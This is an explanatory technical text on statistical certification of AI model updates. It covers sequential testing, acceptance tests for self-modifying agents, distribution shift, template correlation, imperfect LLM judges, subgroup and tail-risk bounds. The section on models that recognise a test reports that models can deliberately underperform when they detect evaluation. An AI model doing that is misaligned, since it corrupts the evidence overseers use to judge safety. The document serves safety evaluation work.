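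| Test number | Error allowance | Most harmful replies that still pass | Chance that a model with a true rate of 2% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 36 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 28 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 22 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 17 | 29% |

A developer who knows in advance that there will be at most 100 updates does better with β/100, which keeps the chance at 97% throughout. The alternative is to enlarge the tests, which only need to grow slowly. Keeping Hoeffding's margin constant takes about 3.3 times as many prompts for the hundredth test as for the first, and about 4.6 times as many for the thousandth.

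Small improvements are harder to detect than a large gap below a threshold, so shrinking allowances weaken improvement tests sooner. Wu and colleagues calculated their test's power to detect an average improvement of 0.10, where each comparison scores +1 or −1, using at most 512 comparisons. The power was 28.7% at a level of 0.05 and 4.6% at the level of the tenth test. No test at that level and sample size could have a power above 14.6%.

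They also prove that if each test can produce only a limited amount of evidence, in a precise sense, and the allowances have a finite total, the system will almost surely accept only finitely many updates. This result concerns the very distant future. In the table's setting, even a perfect test result fails once the allowance drops below 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes about 30 billion tests. They add that the theorem does not apply if the tests keep growing, so it does not mean that every safe system must eventually stop improving.

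The choice of schedule matters less than whether its allowances add up to the right total. Sengupta uses allowances proportional to 1/(k ln²(k + 1)), which shrink slightly more slowly. He points out that scaling them by one half, an obvious choice, would make them add up to 1.69 times the intended budget. He divides by 3.39 instead, which gives the hundredth test an allowance of 0.000007.

With fresh data, the developer can do much better by using up the error allowance only when an update fails its test. A safe update that passes cannot be a false certificate, so its test uses none of the allowance. If an unsafe update passes, the series already contains a false certificate, whatever happens in later tests. The developer can therefore restore the allowance whenever an update passes. In the simplest version, the developer tests every update at the full β = 0.05 and ends the series when an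 update first fails. The chance of ever certifying an unsafe model is at most 5%, because the first unsafe update would have to pass.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng and colleagues applied this kind of recycling to a reused test set and also accounted for the similarity between successive versions. Two versions that make nearly the same predictions tend to get the same examples right by chance, so treating their errors as separate risks makes the tests too strict. In their experiments, the new procedures approved substantially more beneficial modifications than earlier methods while controlling the rate of bad approvals.

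### Acceptance tests for self-modifying agents

Repeated testing has become a practical problem for AI agents that modify themselves. These agents use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps, and they can propose changes to their own instructions, tools or code. Most keep a change if it raises the score on a small set of examples. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports whichever looks significant.

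**SGM.** Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving the change is useful. In SGM, Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test. They run the candidate and the current version on the same newly drawn examples, and accept the candidate if the test shows a gain at level β_k. If the chosen score and the distribution of examples stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − β, every accepted change improves the score.

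The latest version of the paper claims less than the October 2025 original. Wu and colleagues no longer count their earlier results on CIFAR-10 or the game LunarLander as certified improvements, because the bounds they reported did not support that description. They now treat a run of 40 proposals on ImageNet-100, a larger image collection, as exploratory. For CIFAR-100, they say the earlier gain of 5.51 percentage points came from using a different baseline, and that a matched comparison gives a gain of 1.54 points.

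The new evidence includes a run on ImageNet-100 with two tests, each on 25,000 random draws from one pool of about 50,000 images. In the first test, only the candidate was right on 3,941 draws and only the current model was right on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. It then trained another candidate from the adopted model. The new candidate had scored 0.43 points better on development data, but in the second test only it was right on 401 draws and only the adopted model was right on 405, and the system rejected it. The run shows that the procedure works from end to end, but two tests are too few to show how often it makes mistakes.

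In simulations with 40 rounds of proposals, SGM accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for uncorrected tests, which each used the full 5%. SGM also accepted fewer useful changes. When the larger improvements were worth 0.10, it accepted 0.32 useful changes per run, while the uncorrected tests accepted 1.30. Almost all of the errors SGM avoided were changes with no effect, and harmful ones were very rare under either rule.

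PACE (ZayxShawn) uses a betting test to decide whether an agent should keep an edited prompt. The old and new prompts answer the same problems, and the test counts only the problems that exactly one of them gets right. It multiplies its wealth by 1.5 when the new prompt wins and by 0.5 when the old one does. The agent keeps the edit if the wealth reaches 20, which can happen after eight straight wins for the new prompt.

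The experiments used small Qwen2.5 models, mostly on school mathematics, with 40 problems for deciding whether to accept an edit and 120 others for checking those decisions. In one experiment, the models' answers were partly random and no large improvement was available. An agent that kept every edit with a higher score made 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them brought no gain on the 120 check problems. With PACE, the agent made fewer than one change per run. Another experiment hid one large improvement among the proposed edits, and PACE accepted only that edit in all five runs.

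The guarantee limits each candidate that is no improvement to at most a 5% chance of passing, so a hundred such candidates could produce up to five false acceptances on average. The agent also reuses the same 40 problems, and earlier results can influence later proposals. Under Ville's inequality, the guarantee holds even if the agent stops a test at any time, but not if it uses the test data to choose what to test. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem applies to a single candidate and treats the behaviour of the whole loop as an empirical question.

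*SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests edits to an instruction document that an agent consults. It counts the problems that an edit fixes (wins, w) and the ones it breaks (regressions, l), and a weight λ of at least 1 sets how many wins must make up for one regression. The test computes the probability of at least w wins among these w + l problems if each had probability λ/(1 + λ) of being a win. With λ = 1, five wins and three regressions give a probability of 0.36, which is no evidence of improvement, while eight wins and no regressions give 0.004. The edit must also break no more than a set fraction of the problems already solved.

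Wang and colleagues tested SAGE on five benchmarks with four language models, comparing it with an existing system that keeps any edit that raises the total score. SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 of the 20 combinations and the same rate in the other. Its final score was higher in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. On a set of advanced mathematics questions with DeepSeek-V4, the regression rate fell from 36.5% to 0 and the score rose from 34.2 to 48.8.

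These are large gains, but the reported scores have no error bars, and the guarantee again covers only a single comparison. The authors state that they reuse the validation set and do not control the error over a series of edits. They also apply the limit on regressions to the observed fraction, with no margin for sampling error. If an edit breaks none of 20 solved problems, the exact 95% upper bound on the true regression rate is still 14%.

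Sengupta, at JPMorgan Chase, builds on SGM in a larger system called SEA. SEA computes a lower confidence bound on the gain from an edit, subtracts a correction for how the edit may change the tasks the agent encounters, and accepts the edit if the result is above a small negative tolerance. The test can therefore accept edits that cause small losses, and these losses can add up over many edits, as they can under any noninferiority rule.

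Sengupta says that the statistical components come from published work and that he has not proved their combination safe when an agent generates its own data. He left this test out of his live experiments because it took too long to run. SEA solved 28 of 52 software problems with one language model and 34 with another, while a control version solved 24 and 29. These gains come from single runs without the test, so they are evidence for other parts of the system.

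Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, analyse changes to an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Their Two-Gate rule requires a large enough gain on tasks the agent used to fail and a small enough change on tasks it used to solve. The rule uses these two quantities to compute a minimum overall gain for each accepted change. If the error allowances add up to at most β, the total improvement is at least the sum of these minimum gains with probability 1 − β. The developer has to refresh the reference data after each accepted change.

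The rule also has a ceiling. It treats the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a possible loss, so it cannot validate an improvement unless the agent's average reward is below

1 − (1 − Z)c − e

where Z is the failure rate, c the permitted change and e the combined estimation error. For an agent that succeeds on 96% of tasks, with c = 0.02 and e = 0.03, the ceiling is about 95.1%. The rule could not approve any further improvement, even a real one. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses on solved tasks can raise the ceiling.

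| Method | What a pass is meant to show | What the error limit covers | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGM | The candidate scores higher than the current version | The whole series | New draws for each test |
| PACE | The candidate scores higher than the current version | One candidate | The same small set |
| SAGE | Wins outweigh regressions at the chosen weight | One comparison | The same validation set |
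| SEA | Any loss is within a tolerance | The whole series, but unproved for the full system | New runs on each round's tasks |
| Two-Gate | The overall gain exceeds a computed minimum | The whole series | Refreshed after each accepted change |

### Improvement and absolute safety

All five methods compare a candidate with the current version, so none certifies that a model's harm rate is below a fixed safety threshold. An update that lowers the harm rate from 20% to 15% is an improvement but still leaves it far above a threshold of 5%. An update that leaves the harm rate at 2% easily passes a test against that threshold, but a test for lower harm should reject it at least 95% of the time. If the score measures only helpfulness, an update can pass the comparison while its harm rate rises from 2% to 7%.

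The methods for controlling error over a series of updates also work for a safety threshold, with little change. In SGM's proof, a false acceptance can be redefined as adopting a model whose expected loss is above δ. For each update, the system can then run the betting test against δ and accept the update if the wealth reaches 1/β_k. With probability at least 1 − β, no version the system ever adopts has an expected loss above δ.

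A developer usually wants an update to be both safe and an improvement. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a procedure that requires an improvement on one main measure and no unacceptable loss on protected measures, so a large gain on the main measure cannot make up for a failure on a protected one. In the paper's worked example, which has one main measure, two protected measures and a total error budget of 0.05, each statistical bound for the first candidate gets an error allowance of about 0.005. Small losses can still add up if the protected limits are set relative to the latest version, so a safety measure needs a fixed limit.

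The developer does not need to divide the error budget among the measures if the only error that matters is adopting a candidate that violates one of the requirements. Such a candidate must pass the test for the requirement it violates, and the chance of that is at most the test's error allowance. The developer can therefore give the safety test the full allowance for that update and add an improvement test without weakening the safety guarantee.

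## What a certified average does not cover

In the running example, the exact bound certifies a harm rate of at most 0.029, below δ = 0.05. The certificate assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, that the 1,000 prompts were independent, that the scoring was correct, and that the model behaves in use as it did in the test. The developer usually can't tell from the test results whether one of these assumptions is false. Even if they are all true, the certificate covers only the average harm rate.

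### When the prompts change

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance is ε and every loss lies between a and b, the expected loss can rise by at most ε(b − a) from one distribution to the other. In the worst case, probability ε moves from examples with loss a to examples with loss b.

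For a loss of 0 or 1, the harm rate can therefore rise by at most ε, so the certificate still holds for any shift up to 0.05 − 0.029 = 0.021. It may fail if more than 2.1% of traffic changes from prompts the model handles safely to prompts that always draw a harmful reply. A new jailbreak could cause such a change if it spread among users. The safety test of Chittepu and colleagues has the same limitation because it assumes a fixed distribution of prompts.

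**Importance weighting** corrects for a shift that the developer can describe. Each test loss gets the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of prompt x in the test distribution and q(x) is its probability in the new one. The average of w(x) × φ over the test distribution equals the average of φ over the new distribution, because p(x) cancels.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 test prompts were medical and led to 10 of the 20 harmful replies. If half of the new traffic is medical, each medical prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each non-medical prompt gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted harm rate is 0.056, so a model that passed on the old mix probably exceeds the threshold on the new one.

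Weighting also makes the test less precise. The weighted losses lie between 0 and 5 instead of 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's margin grows from 0.039 to 0.19. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which gives about 360 for the 1,000 prompts.

To reweight the test prompts to match new traffic, the developer has to know the weights, and the test distribution has to include every kind of prompt that occurs in the new traffic, because no weight can correct for a kind that the test could never have contained. If the developer estimates the weights, for instance with a classifier that tells old prompts from new ones, the guarantee becomes approximate unless it also allows for the error in the weights. If the replies are easy to score, drawing a fresh test set from the new traffic is simpler.

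**Robust bounds** cover every shift up to a stated size, so the developer doesn't need to know the shift's direction. One method adds ε to the upper bound. Another assumes that no kind of prompt becomes more than Γ times as common, which means no weight exceeds Γ. If the loss is also never negative, the new expected loss is at most Γ times the old one. The running example then stays within its threshold as long as Γ is at most 0.05/0.029, or about 1.7.

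The weakness of a robust bound is that someone has to choose ε or Γ. A developer can measure how the share of medical prompts changes, but can't use modest samples to bound the total variation distance between two distributions of text, because almost no prompt appears twice.

Attackers choose inputs to make the model fail, so its average loss on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to its loss under attack. In *PROSAC*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) certify the average loss under attack. Their test limits the probability of declaring this average below a threshold when it is above it. They applied the test to image classifiers under several known attack methods and found that larger models were generally more robust than smaller ones. A certificate for one attack method does not cover a stronger method invented later.

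### When deployment changes the outcomes

A model can also change the data that people later use to judge it. Doctors use a risk score called ASPRE to find pregnant women at high risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure, and give them aspirin to prevent it. Suppose a patient's risk would be 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If the score leads doctors to treat patients like her, only 10% of them will become ill. A new score fitted to their records would rate such patients as low-risk, and doctors who trusted it might stop treating them.

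A held-out test drawn from the same records would not reveal the mistake, because the new score predicts the recorded outcomes well and could pass by a large margin.

*Holdout Sets for Safe Predictive Model Updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a random part of the population outside the system. These patients get no score, and doctors treat them as they would if the score did not exist. Researchers then fit the new score to these patients' outcomes. Using patients who received a score but no treatment isn't enough, because the score helped decide who went untreated. The people in this "holdout set" receive different care from other patients, and a developer who also wanted to certify the new score would have to keep some of them out of the fitting.

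The patients in the holdout set lose the benefit of the score, but if the set is too small, the new score will be less accurate for everyone else. For ASPRE, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate that a holdout set of around 10,000 people would minimise cases of pre-eclampsia over time. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the total harm can grow as slowly as N^(2/3) in a population of N people, so the harm per person falls as the population grows. They acknowledge that withholding a useful score looks ethically doubtful, but argue that the alternatives make the score inaccurate for the whole population.

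The correction that Sengupta builds into SEA's test, described earlier, deals with a similar problem in self-modifying agents.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Developers often build a large test set by filling in a few templates. Suppose the 1,000 prompts in the running example came from 50 templates with 20 variants each. If the model fails on one variant, it will probably fail on others of the same template, so the 20 variants provide less information than 20 unrelated prompts.

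The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in results that lies between templates rather than within them. With m prompts per template, the effective sample size is

N_eff = N/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the denominator is 10.5 and the 1,000 prompts are worth about 95. A harm rate of 2% then corresponds to about 2 harmful replies in 95, for which the exact bound is 0.065 instead of 0.029. The developer could no longer certify the model. (This calculation is only a guide, because the exact bound requires independent examples, not an effective number of them.)

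Correlations this high occur in practice. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The template explained about three quarters of the variation in a small model's results. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points with 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points with 100 problems from 10 templates. In the 10-template case, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

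The effect was even larger in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice with about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Correlation among questions from the same rule averaged 0.9 across 30 models, so the whole test gave only as much information as about 130 independent questions. This widened the 95% margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 points.

Other groupings matter less. In Miller's examples, clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.88 for a mathematics test translated into many languages, but by only 1.10 for one of the reading tests. Groups may also be unlabelled. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) grouped prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and found that widely used benchmarks contain fewer independent prompts than their size suggests.

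The developer can restore the guarantee by treating each template as one example. The steps are:

1. Draw the templates at random from the population that the certificate is about.
2. Test the same number of variants of each template.
3. Average the loss within each template.
4. Apply a bound for graded losses to these averages.

The template averages are independent even though the prompts are not. With 50 templates and an average loss of 0.02, the kl bound is 0.11, so the update fails certification. About 250 templates would be enough to certify it at the same average loss. Adding variants of the same 50 templates would not help, since the kl bound depends only on the average loss and the number of templates.

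A less demanding method is to estimate ρ from earlier tests and widen the margin by the square root of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. On GSM-Symbolic, this raised the coverage of the intervals for single attempts to between 93% and 98%. Resampling whole templates from the test gave only 85% coverage with ten templates. Both methods are approximate. If the developer wrote the templates instead of sampling them from real use, correcting for dependence cannot make them representative of what users ask.

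### When the judge makes mistakes

People can't read thousands of replies after every update, so developers often use a second language model to judge which ones are harmful. If the judge catches only half of the harmful replies, the measured harm rate is half the true rate. The certified rate of 0.029 then allows a true rate of 0.058, which is above the threshold.

Let h be the judge's hit rate, the probability that it flags a harmful reply, and f its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a harmless one. If the true harm rate is p, the judge flags replies at the rate

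r = h × p + f × (1 − p)

and solving for p gives

p = (r − f)/(h − f)

The formula assumes that h is larger than f. It comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to correct the results of imperfect diagnostic tests.

The developer doesn't know r, h or f exactly. The harm rate p is highest when r is high and h and f are low. Since f can't be below 0, the simplest valid upper bound on p sets f to 0 and divides an upper bound on r by a lower bound on h. Each of these two bounds gets half of the allowed error, β/2 = 0.025.

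With 20 flagged replies in 1,000, the exact upper bound on r at this stricter level is 0.031. Suppose people have identified 100 harmful replies from the updated model, and the judge flags 80 of them. The exact lower bound on h is then 0.71, so the harm rate is at most 0.031/0.71 ≈ 0.043 and the update passes. If the judge had flagged only 70, the bound on the harm rate would be 0.051 and the update would fail. When the judge raises many false alarms, this bound is too strict, and the developer can divide β by three and also use a lower bound on f.

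Finding the 100 harmful replies takes the most work, because at a harm rate of 2% people would have to read about 5,000 random replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the examples used to measure the judge need not contain the same share of harmful replies as the test, so the developer can include extra ones. But the judge's hit and false-alarm rates must be the same in both sets, and harmful replies collected by a known attack may be easier for the judge to recognise than the ones users would meet.

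Lee and colleagues combine the Rogan–Gladen formula with an approximate confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates. In simulations with 1,000 test examples and 200 human labels, their 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained it, except where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out.

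Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, apply the same idea to safety certificates by converting the threshold. The flagged rate must be below

δ′ = f + (h − f)δ

minus a margin that covers sampling error in the test and in the estimates of h and f. With h = 0.5 and f = 0, δ′ is 0.025, so the running example fails, as it should.

The researchers claim a finite-sample guarantee in their abstract, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as one over the square root of the sample sizes. One of these sizes is the number of harmful replies with human labels. If people label 100 random replies from a model with a 2% harm rate, that number is about two, and the theorem guarantees very little. The researchers acknowledge that their normal approximation can be poor for rare failures and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for future versions.

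A judge may not reduce the number of human labels needed when harm is rare. Feng and colleagues derive a condition under which their method is more likely than a test using only the human labels to pass a safe model. For a model with a 2% harm rate and δ = 0.05, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies meets the condition only if it flags fewer than about 0.5% of harmless ones. Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. None was accurate enough to beat the same number of human labels used directly, although one judge was on an easier benchmark.

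The developer should also measure the judge's error rates again after each update. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. One judge's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Using one model's error rates to correct the other's score introduces a bias that grows as this difference shrinks, and in one comparison it made the better model appear worse with high confidence. Fine-tuning can also change a judge's error rates, as when the Qwen model described earlier began to give single-letter replies that Llama Guard wrongly marked as unsafe.

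The judge tends to repeat its mistakes, so having it rate the same output several times doesn't solve the problem. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output. Without some such correction, the certificate covers only the judge's scores, just as the certificate in High-Confidence Safe RLHF covers only the cost model's scores.

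### Models that recognise a test

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a report from APIsec Research Labs, notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. If a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test, the test measures only its behaviour under test, whether it uses 1,000 prompts or a million. The developer can make the test harder to recognise by using real requests in the setting where people use the model, but the certificate can't show whether this has worked.

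### Groups that the average hides

Suppose 2% of prompts are in Welsh, and the model gives harmful replies to all of those and to no others. Its overall harm rate is 2%, so it passes the test in the running example more than 99.9% of the time, even though people who write in Welsh get a harmful reply every time.

The certificate does limit the harm rate in large groups. A group can't have more harmful replies than there are in total, so if it sends a share s of all prompts, its harm rate is at most 0.029/s. This guarantees a rate of 5% or less only for groups that send at least 58% of the prompts. If a group sends 2.9% or less, all of its replies could be harmful without violating the certificate.

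To protect smaller groups, the developer has to test each one on its own prompts. If the developer adopts the update only when every group passes, each test can use the full β = 0.05, as when testing several safety requirements. The developer has to divide β among the groups only if it wants to make a separate claim about each, for example to release the model just to the groups that passed.

This requires more prompts, as the table shows for a model with a true harm rate of 2% in each of ten groups.

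| Prompts per group | Prompts in total | Chance that one group passes | Chance that all ten pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 40% | about 0.01% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 76% | 7% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 97% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99% |

The original 1,000 prompts are far too few for ten groups. The developer also has to collect prompts from small groups deliberately, since a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten from a group that sends 1% of the traffic. This method can't protect groups that nobody thought to list.

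### Quantiles and the worst cases

For a graded loss such as a toxicity score, the developer may care more about the worst replies than about the average. A quantile bound certifies that, say, 99% of replies score below some value. It needs no assumption about the range or shape of the losses.

The simplest upper bound on the 99th percentile is the highest score in the test. It fails only if all N replies score below the true 99th percentile, which has probability at most 0.99^N. With 299 replies this is just under 5%, so the bound holds with 95% confidence. With 1,000 replies, the developer can use the fifth-highest score, which is usually lower. Bounding the 99.9th percentile takes at least 2,995 replies, the same number needed to certify a harm rate of one in a thousand.

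A quantile bound doesn't limit how bad the remaining 1% are. For that, the developer can bound the average of the worst cases, which financial risk managers call conditional value at risk. For the worst share α of replies, this average is at most

t + (1/α) × E[max(φ − t, 0)]

for any number t, and the best t makes the two equal. The developer chooses t using the candidate set and then uses the test set to bound the expectation, which is the average amount by which losses exceed t. Dividing by α magnifies the margin. For the worst 5% it becomes 20 times as large, so a margin of the same size takes up to 400 times as many examples under Hoeffding's inequality.

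Suppose toxicity scores lie between 0 and 1 and the developer chooses t = 0.4. Across 1,000 replies, the average excess over t is 0.005, counting replies below t as zero, and the standard deviation of the excess is 0.03. The estimated average score for the worst 5% of replies is then 0.4 + 0.005/0.05 = 0.50. Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.96, which is almost useless, but the empirical Bernstein bound gives 0.66.

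If the worst 5% of replies have an average loss of at most 0.66, then the losses on replies to any group that sends at least 5% of the prompts also average at most 0.66, even if no one has identified that group. The same limit applies after any shift in which no kind of prompt becomes more than 20 times as common. For a yes/no loss, this bound adds no information beyond the harm rate, because the average loss over the worst share α is the harm rate divided by α, capped at 1.

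All these bounds depend on a loss that measures how bad each reply is. If the developer has clipped the loss, the bounds don't limit how far the original loss can exceed the cap.

### Scale and rare harms

A low harm rate can still produce many harmful replies when a model handles many requests. At a harm rate of 2.9%, ten million requests produce 290,000 harmful replies on average. If the developer can tolerate only 1,000 harmful replies in that many requests, the threshold has to be 0.01%. Certifying that threshold takes about 30,000 test replies, all of them harmless.

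Every harmful reply also counts the same, whether it contains an insult or instructions for a weapon. The developer can test the most serious harms separately against a much stricter threshold, but certifying a limit of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 replies, all free of those harms.

Kaur calculates how little a smaller test can show about such harms. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to certify a harm rate of 1%, but too small to show much about whether an update has halved a harm rate of 0.1%. Getting no harmful replies to the 520 requests is 0.77 times as likely at the old rate as at the new one, so that result hardly favours either. Lowering the ratio to a tenth would take about 4,600 prompts with no harmful replies.

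Skilled attackers may provide stronger evidence. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an attack has a 90% chance of success if the model is unsafe and a 10% chance if it is safe. A single failed attack is then about as strong evidence of safety as 4,400 harmless replies in the halving example. If the attack were equally likely to succeed either way, its failure would provide no evidence. Developers rarely know these two probabilities, so although a failed attack is useful evidence, it does not by itself give a certificate with a stated β.
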